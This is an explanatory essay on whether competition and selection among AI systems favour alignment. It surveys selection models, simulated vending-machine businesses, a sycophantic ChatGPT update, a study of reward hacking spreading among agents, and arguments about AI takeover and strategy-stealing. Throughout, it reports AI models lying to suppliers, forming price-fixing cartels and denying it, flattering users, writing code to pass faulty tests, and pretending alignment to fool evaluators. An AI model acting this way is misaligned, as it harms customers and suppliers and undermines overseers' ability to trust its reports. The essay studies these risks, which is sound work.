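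The most successful farmers shared with people and excluded others from trade only when enough of the population did the same. This condition protected them from losing most of their trading partners when they were in the minority. But Chassang assumes that farmers can see each other's rules before trading. This kind of enforcement would be much harder if a system could advertise one set of rules and follow another.

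### Whether some alignment is enough

Selection may favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies increase human population growth, self-directed copies reduce it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If one aligned copy does as much good as one self-directed copy does harm, and AI's influence has no limit, at least half the copies must be aligned for people to survive. In the worked example, the aligned share never exceeds 20 per cent without rewards.

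The result also depends on whether AI needs people. If AI can outgrow the human population without human help and its aligned share stays below the required level, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero. If AI cannot recover from shocks on its own, a shrinking human population gives it less help, so AI numbers also fall and the pressure on people eases. In the intermediate cases, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran one such case with 1,000 random sequences of shocks, and alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them.

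Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of values for accuracy, shock frequency, cost and the required share to see how demanding the requirement is. With no rewards or self-restoration, only 2.4 per cent of the sets gave enough alignment. A reward of 20 per cent of a copy's ordinary yield raised this to 36.4 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a probability that people will survive.

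A high share of aligned systems would not rule out a rare disaster either. Harris shows that if one unsuccessful system could do unlimited damage, the expected outcome for people can be catastrophic even when nearly every system in the population approaches the highest attainable fitness.

### Alignment under human control

People can also limit the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. Suppose honestly serving people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to serve them reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of honest systems and 10 per cent of openly self-directed ones, and never detect those that pretend. Honest systems then grow fastest only if the limit removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the successors of a system judged to be self-directed.

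A penalty above that range does too much damage to honest systems that evaluators misjudge. With a 90 per cent penalty, honest systems keep on average about 82 per cent of their potential growth, while pretenders keep 85 per cent. If evaluators misjudged only 5 per cent of honest systems, no penalty would be too strong in this example, so better tests may do more good than harsher penalties.

Alignment that depends on control can fade when control ends. If people then help systems at random, serving people reduces a lineage's relative size by 5 per cent each AI generation, and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation, the effect is large. After one human generation, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage's size to that of a fully self-directed one would typically have fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

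The decline can be much slower if self-directed systems are rare at first and people still direct some help to aligned ones. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, the average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more during the first human generation, although it would eventually fall to between 20 and 48 per cent. The median time to get close to the final level ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. A population could therefore look safe for a long time after its aligned share had begun to fall. If AI systems designed their successors within minutes, as Hendrycks expects, the same number of generations could pass in days.

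### Selection through imperfect tests

Lo and Zhao treat the accuracy of people's choices as fixed. In practice, developers select models partly by their scores on alignment tests, and models that exploit a test's weaknesses can also score well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, an April 2026 study by Jonathan Eicher, uses simulated models to examine this problem.

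Each model in the simulation is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's alignment test score and another for how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and harm affects copying only if the test detects it.

One experiment drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. Deceptive beliefs ended at about 32 per cent of the population when they started at 10 per cent, and at about 55 per cent when they started at half.

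The rise from 10 to 32 per cent overstates the effect of selection, because the starting figure counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the final figure counts every harmful belief that raises the score. Some of these come from the neutral cluster, where the average belief does very little good. A simpler experiment allows a fairer comparison. When test scores had no relation to real value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs was a quarter at the start, and the actual share was about 35 per cent at the end. When scores matched real value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive at the end.

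Relying more heavily on test scores barely changed the deceptive share when models were exact copies of their parents. When beliefs could also change at random between generations, strong selection produced test scores 38 per cent higher than it did without such changes. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen rapid progress, but the average real value remained slightly negative and fell a little as selection became stronger.

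Eicher then tried several remedies. Making evaluators better at recognising real value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores, which a developer might be reluctant to accept. Used alone, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced real value. Combining both remedies with random changes in beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased real value, without a clear loss in scores.

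The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the percentages are not predictions about real chatbots. The simulation also leaves out customers who notice harm and switch to another product, so it is most relevant to harms that customers cannot easily see. If the same process gradually made real tests less accurate, it could undermine Lo and Zhao's result, since a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent is enough to eliminate alignment in the worked example.

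### The assumptions behind the result

Lo and Zhao's conclusion that selection can favour alignment depends on several assumptions:

- Copies in a lineage act independently, which allows the lineage to maintain a mixture. If they all act alike in each generation, selection usually favours either full alignment or none. In the worked example, people would then need an accuracy of about 99.4 per cent for full alignment to win. This is a serious problem for the model, because copies with the same weights and instructions may well behave alike.
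- Shocks hit all the copies together and are independent from one generation to the next. There is no good record of such events from which to estimate *p*.
- Serving people has a cost that does not depend on what other systems do. In many markets the service is what earns the money, which in the model amounts to a reward.
- People can recognise aligned behaviour more often than not, and AI systems do not become better at fooling them.
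- The best mixture already exists among the competing lineages, and selection has enough time to make it common.
- AI systems do not anticipate selection or try to influence the people who evaluate them, although more capable systems might.

Rewards depend on fewer of these assumptions than insurance does. If the expected reward makes up for the disadvantage of being aligned, full alignment wins even when all copies act alike and shocks are very rare. But people still have to recognise which systems deserve the reward.

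### What open weights might change

Lo and Zhao do not apply their model to open weights, so what follows is inferred from their formulas. Publishing an AI system's weights probably makes shared shocks less frequent, because no company can shut down every copy. That makes the system more reliable for its users but makes alignment less valuable as insurance against shocks. In the worked example, at 90 per cent accuracy, reducing the probability of a shock from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the aligned share from about 8 per cent to zero. A flaw in the weights could still affect every copy at once.

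Open weights might also make people less accurate in choosing which models to help. Someone who restarts a downloaded model after a failure may favour one that obeys its operator, regardless of how it affects strangers. But outside tests of open models would help careful buyers choose.

Open release does not directly increase a lineage's capacity to restore itself, because a person who restarts a downloaded copy is still providing human help. It might do so indirectly, since an AI agent able to rent a server could download its own weights instead of stealing them.

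Open release also makes it easier to create less aligned versions. The model predicts that if people stop favouring alignment, the least aligned type in the population will eventually dominate, so a single new version could change the outcome.

Rewards could still work, because hospitals and governments can spend only on tested systems without controlling anyone's weights. Less accurate tests would require larger rewards. At 70 per cent accuracy, for example, a reward of 25 per cent of a copy's ordinary yield would cover a 10 per cent cost of alignment. Like liability rules, rewards would have little influence on criminals.

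## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems compete for approval or profit

Hendrycks argues that AI systems with fewer constraints will earn more, and Lo and Zhao calculate how large a reward would cancel such an advantage, but neither measures the advantage. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems compete for customers, and from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released partly because users liked it.

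### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different life story, chose between the pitches. El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The audience's choices determined which messages shaped the next version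 of the model, so this was a small-scale form of selection, though it ran for only one generation.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results for the second version of the training. A win rate above 50 per cent means the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
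|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story said at least 78.

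The best-known figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The 14 per cent rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of those runs GPT-4o flagged the same share of Llama's pitches as misleading before and after training. The near tripling of false claims in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing.

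Greater deception did not always accompany greater success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average election disinformation did not. Training for approval therefore seems to make models less truthful in many cases, but it is less clear that the false claims win over the audience.

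Simulated customers might not share real people's preferences, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted.

### What one-off choices leave out

Both the people and the simulated customers chose once and never received the product. A real buyer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time.

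Suppose 200 people choose between two similar sellers. One seller would win 100 of them with an honest pitch, or 112 with an exaggerated one. If each sale brings in $10 of profit, exaggerating earns an extra $120. Four returns would cancel that gain if each one lost the seller the $10 and cost another $20 to handle. But returns only discourage exaggeration if buyers notice it. Voters cannot return a candidate, and few readers will ever check the number of deaths reported in a social media post.

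The simulation also omits the law. American law bans deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou based their check for misleading pitches on that ban. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task, but they found no similar block on training for sales or social media engagement. Nobody could have rejected any of the training on Qwen and Llama, because those models have open weights.

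El and Zou suggest that real users, who can use outside knowledge, might punish invented claims and so reduce the problem. Their experiment is best read as testing what happens when people reward a message before they can check whether it is true.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a real product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to give answers that score well on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

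User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy and sided with the users. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

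OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed its system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release.

The episode shows that selection for approval can produce a trait the developer doesn't want, even when the developer controls every copy. It is weaker evidence that the market corrects such mistakes. OpenAI was watching user feedback that weekend, but it did not mention customers leaving in its account. It had also ignored a warning from its own testers because the early feedback was good.

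OpenAI could not have withdrawn downloaded copies this way, but its control also let it deliver the faulty version to everyone within two days. A bad update to an open model would probably spread more slowly but last much longer.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has produced the longest series of results on honesty and profit. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs instructs each model to do whatever it takes to make money.

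The early results seemed to support the selection argument. Futurism reported that Claude, trying to beat its competitors in the Arena, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied having done so.

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices at times, but that the testers found none of the lying they had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The mistakes that reduced its earnings had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged too much for Coke. It did much better when the testers set it to reason less before acting, probably because it then forgot less.

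Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Lying may explain part of the difference, because a negotiator who will not invent a cheaper offer from a competitor has one fewer way to get a discount. The comparison does not show how much came from lying and how much from skill.

The next model reversed the pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it lied to a supplier about a competing quote and proposed every price-fixing deal in five Arena runs. It earned less than Opus 4.7 when running a business alone. In the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted such deals but did not propose them, and behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted one.

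Later models earned more, and the testers again found deception. The table gives average balances for models running a machine without competitors.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented offers from other suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others and sought power over competitors |
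| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid the fact that suppliers had sent goods twice |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and misstated agreed terms |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models in its title colluded with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers. Since both GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 did so, whether a model deceived suppliers cannot explain why GPT-6 Sol earned 56 per cent more. The gaps between the middle three models in the table are too small to mean much, since Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

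The most profitable models were therefore not consistently the least honest. Deception was common among the high earners, but some dishonest models did badly, and GPT-5.5 beat two of them without colluding. Comparing different models cannot show how much deception affects profit, because the models also differ in skill. A better test would run the same model many times, with and without a rule against deceiving suppliers.

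### Whether simulated results carry over to real businesses

Many of these models suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the model might not behave the same way in a live business.

A model can also score lower because it suspects it is being tested. According to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper describing the vending-machine test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, placed only small orders, and ranked twelfth. A low score caused by such suspicion is weak evidence about whether honesty is profitable.

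But an ordinary safety test may also give the wrong impression. Only days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the Arena, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Andon Labs' Petersson argues that nobody has established that AI models can tell a test from reality as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

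Cheating also has unusually few consequences in the simulated market. The business ends after a year, so a good reputation is worth nothing on the last day, and a supplier who loses goods cannot sue.

Andon Labs has begun testing models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent their own businesses and sell to real customers. One of the businesses, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but spent little, and came first with an average loss of $89. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, so the models had less opportunity to profit from deception than in the simulation. The 77-hour run was too short to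 show whether honest businesses keep more customers, but a longer one could.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Dishonesty can also become more common when nobody copies the dishonest systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any problem they could not solve properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

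Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the file contained any examples.

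Catching cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats in the file also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the file did not say whether the earlier cheat had passed, and 82 per cent cheated if it marked the cheat as accepted.

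Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

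These agents imitated each other, which is different from selection. In selection, an honest system can stay honest while its share of the population shrinks, because people make more copies of dishonest ones. In Vaid's experiments, the number of copies didn't matter and the weights never changed. The same agents behaved differently after reading each other's work.

Imitation works faster than selection, but it may be easier to reverse. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. A company could therefore remove much of the effect by starting again with new agents and a clean file.

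The change could become permanent if a developer trained its next model on the accepted work, including the cheats. Vaid considers it an open question whether that would cause lasting misalignment. Selection could also act on how easily a model picks up bad habits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company that needs working software would have good reason to choose it over GPT-5.6 Luna, but one that only counts passed tests would have reason to choose Luna.

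### The case that markets reward safety

Businesses usually succeed by giving customers what they want, and few customers want software that fakes its results. On this view, competition should make AI more reliable, with lawsuits and regulation dealing with the exceptions. The simulated market in which Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers fits this view.

AI companies use good conduct as a selling point. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised the win in April 2026 and noted that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* explains that Anthropic's founders hoped for something more ambitious. They expected competition on safety to start a "race to the top" in which other companies had to improve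 as well.

The vending-machine results show neither such a race nor a race to the bottom. Claude's conduct improved with Opus 4.8 in May, then got worse with Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic's July and September models both deceived suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, five months after Altman praised its predecessor's clean win. These are only a few simulations, and customers may not have heard of them, so they are weak evidence about what the market rewards. But if honesty towards suppliers were a strong selling point, developers would probably maintain it once they had achieved it.

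Competition from free models could either encourage or discourage safety. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* takes seriously the possibility that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI will never cover their costs, because open models soon catch up and become good enough for most customers. A closed developer in that position needs an advantage its competitors cannot easily copy. A long record of reliability might be one, but only with customers who care more about reliability than price.

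Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, since a shopper who buys a falsely advertised product may have a legal claim. But El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from disinformation and deceptive marketing, and that companies may pay only if a court holds them liable. Liability therefore deters companies most when a victim knows about the deception, can prove it and has lost enough to make a case worthwhile.

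### Honesty towards customers and towards everyone else

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule against cheating every time in Vaid's programming tests, but it invented past prices when it negotiated with simulated suppliers in Andon Labs' test. The tests differ in many ways. For example, Vaid explicitly banned cheating, while Andon Labs told models to do whatever it took to make money. But the difference in behavior also fits the incentives, because faked code harms the company that pays for the model, while a false price history saves that company money at the supplier's expense.

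Paying users are best placed to reward honesty, but they don't do so reliably. A company that catches its AI agent faking test results can switch to another, but the people who gave a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up were rewarding it for misleading them.

A deceived supplier has no say in which model the buyer uses, but suppliers can demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with a company that has cheated them. A business that needs the same suppliers for years therefore has some reason to want an honest agent. Suppliers who deal with a customer only once have weaker protection.

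Developers may also be training models to avoid only the misconduct that people can easily spot. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits depended on how easily someone would detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Harm to outsiders is often the hardest to detect, because the person reviewing the agent's work sees only a higher profit.

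Market rewards for good conduct are weakest when an agent takes a little from many people. In one Arena run, Opus 4.8 agreed with its competitors to raise the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, which would take a $1.50 drink to $2.01. The machine's owner would be pleased, and no customer would sue over 51 cents, even if they knew about the agreement. Stopping this takes a competition authority acting for all the customers, or a developer that notices the same price-fixing emails in thousands of businesses, which the developer of a downloaded model would never see.

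## The strategy-stealing argument: whether aligned systems can keep their share

Competition works against aligned AI systems only if being aligned puts them at a disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to think the disadvantage could be small. Suppose an uncontrolled AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It first needs money, computers and allies. People with an equally capable AI that does what they ask can tell it to make the same investments, and they can keep the profits. If they can copy everything the uncontrolled AI does to gain influence, each side keeps roughly the share of influence it started with.

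Christiano illustrates the argument with a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. People should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. On this view, unaligned systems can take over only if they have an advantage that others cannot copy.

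"Aligned" here means aligned with the people who operate the system, so an aligned system need not be considerate towards anyone else. If the argument is right, people, including criminals and dictators, will keep their existing shares of influence.

### Why it is an assumption

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they had moved second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

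The proof applies only to games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move does no harm. Neither condition is guaranteed in real competition. Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to plan with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that it is a goal rather than an assumption, since making it true would take a great deal of work. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name.

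### Where copying breaks down

Christiano thinks the most important way the argument could fail is that people may not learn how to align AI at all. Building a very capable AI would then be a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's. Other people could build the same AI, but they wouldn't benefit from it.

Aligned systems may also be slower or more expensive. A developer that tests a model for three months before using it falls behind one that doesn't, and a developer that doesn't care about disaster can try methods that others consider too dangerous. Christiano expects reckless accidents to be a smaller problem than deliberate attempts to cause extinction, but a commercial competitor can gain from recklessness long before anything goes wrong. The vending-machine results also don't establish how much of a disadvantage honesty is.

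Threats favour those with less to lose. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot usefully copy this threat, because it would be threatening to destroy mostly its own property. People are also physically vulnerable in ways that software is not, so an AI could threaten them with an engineered plague. (Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses of their own, since they depend on complex infrastructure.)

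A majority can also stop the minority instead of imitating it. That works against a large project that needs many data centres, but less well against a few people with a downloaded model, who might need little equipment and attract no attention until they were ready.

People may also be unable to supervise the strategies they copy. Dai argued that an AI which defers to its users' wishes will also act on their mistakes, and that users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. For example, a business owner's AI might propose a financial plan too complicated for the owner to follow. Rejecting the plan gives a less cautious competitor an advantage, but approving it blindly effectively puts the AI in charge.

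Christiano replied that the owner could give a broad instruction, such as to make money while keeping the owner in control of the company. The AI would learn from an even more capable AI system which resources were worth having. This answers the point about complexity, but the approach then depends on the more capable system being aligned.

In the same discussion, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This failure has the best evidence, since users approved of the flattering GPT-4o update.

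Finally, people want things other than influence. If they invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent in the long-term future, while an unaligned AI invests all of its 1 per cent, the AI's share of long-term influence rises to about 9 per cent (1 ÷ 10.9). Christiano regards this as a one-time gain, part of which a majority could recover through taxes. Dai thought even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what the future might offer.

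### Goals that are a handicap in themselves

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the problem would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal may take a lot of resources, and technical research can reduce the amount needed. But the goal itself may put the AI at a disadvantage. For example, an AI that has learned perfectly never to lie, cheat or steal still has to compete with systems that do.

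Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust-like" system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose it reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A system that aimed to build anything there, even paperclips, would not do this, so the locust-like system would reach more galaxies first.

Agreements cannot solve this, although they can solve many other wasteful contests. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both can gain from a treaty. Locusts want to burn resources, so they would reject a treaty to save them.

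Carlsmith concedes that this example is deliberately as difficult as possible, and that real competition may never produce such a system. Milder versions, such as the self-directed copies in Lo and Zhao's model, are easier to imagine.

The obvious remedy is to prevent such systems from appearing or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening because it might require strict limits on reproduction, technology and military power, and whoever enforced them could become a tyrant or halt progress. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restraint. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier when he argued for a singleton.

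### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman had earlier replied to the problem of locusts. He imagines two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time, one that wants to create happy lives and one that wants only to expand. Shulman argues that the first will be almost exactly as competitive, because it can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy lives.

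The handicap is tiny in his example. A space probe already has to carry a vast amount of information, and instructions to create happy lives later would add perhaps one part in a billion. If this slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. Random differences between journeys would matter far more.

Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before this handicap can become decisive, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Shulman also expects digital error correction to keep the instructions intact, whereas living things change a little with every generation.

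The argument requires the altruists to keep to their plan for billions of years and then defend what they have taken. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders would have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk put the probability of such an advantage at about 80 per cent, and therefore estimated that unrestrained competition with locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent.

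Whether Shulman's argument applies to AI today depends largely on whether a system can postpone the behaviour that puts it at a disadvantage. A company that plans to give its profits to charity can reinvest them for ten years first, but a sales agent that must be honest cannot deceive its customers in the meantime. The argument therefore covers goals about how to use resources but not rules about how to acquire them. It also offers little reassurance to people who need an AI's help now, since they cannot wait until the expansion is over.

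### How far open models lag behind

Scott Alexander uses similar reasoning when he hopes that aligned closed models could use a lead of about six months to prepare for open ones. He adds that most people who download a model can use it but not improve it, because improving it takes the resources of a leading company. They are therefore unlikely to overtake the closed models on their own. But the companies that publish open models keep improving them, so the lead lasts only if closed developers advance at least as fast.

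Estimates of closed models' lead over open ones vary with the skill being tested. The research group Epoch AI lists several in *Open-weight models*. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of many tests. For hacking, the main sources are *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes the best open model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

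| Estimate | Published | Skill tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
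| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Alexander's six-month figure is therefore about right for hacking but too long for general ability. The lag also changes from week to week. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

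These figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give their own security teams more time. A hospital that can buy only released products would not get that extra time.

The preparation also has to happen without much political support. Alexander argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has done visible damage. He expects the first serious AI-assisted attacks to bring a crackdown before criminals can do far worse. Reacting after visible damage wouldn't work against an AI planning a takeover, because it would try to stay hidden until it was ready. Governments might then ignore the warning, and the companies would have to do most of the preparing.

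### What a lead is worth

Suppose aligned and unaligned systems both increase their capacity at the same steady rate, where capacity means their total ability to get things done. If capacity doubles every *d* months and the aligned systems are *L* months ahead, they have

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as much capacity. With a six-month lead, that is twice as much if capacity doubles every six months and eight times as much if it doubles every two. The ratio never changes as long as both sides grow equally fast, so a short lead can give a lasting advantage.

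| Capacity doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 9 months | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

The last row uses a real growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Better software also increases what each chip can do, so the true doubling time is probably shorter.

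The assumption of equal growth matters more than the size of the initial lead. If aligned systems start with twice the capacity of unaligned ones and double every six months, while unaligned systems double every five months, the unaligned systems catch up after 30 months. This is the arithmetic behind Hendrycks's argument.

A lead in ability also doesn't guarantee a lead in how much work a given budget buys, because older abilities quickly become cheap. AISI compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. On hacking tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For work that both can do, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Defenders can buy the cheaper model too, but it helps them only if they have a use for it.

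### When attack is cheaper than defence

Greater capacity doesn't guarantee safety if preventing an attack takes much more capacity than carrying one out. If prevention takes ten times as much, a defender with eight times the attacker's capacity can't stop everything the attacker tries. To reach ten times the capacity, the defender would need a lead of nearly 7 months if capacity doubled every two months, and about 20 months if it doubled every six. If prevention took only a tenth of the capacity needed to attack, defenders could be safe even with far less capacity than the attackers.

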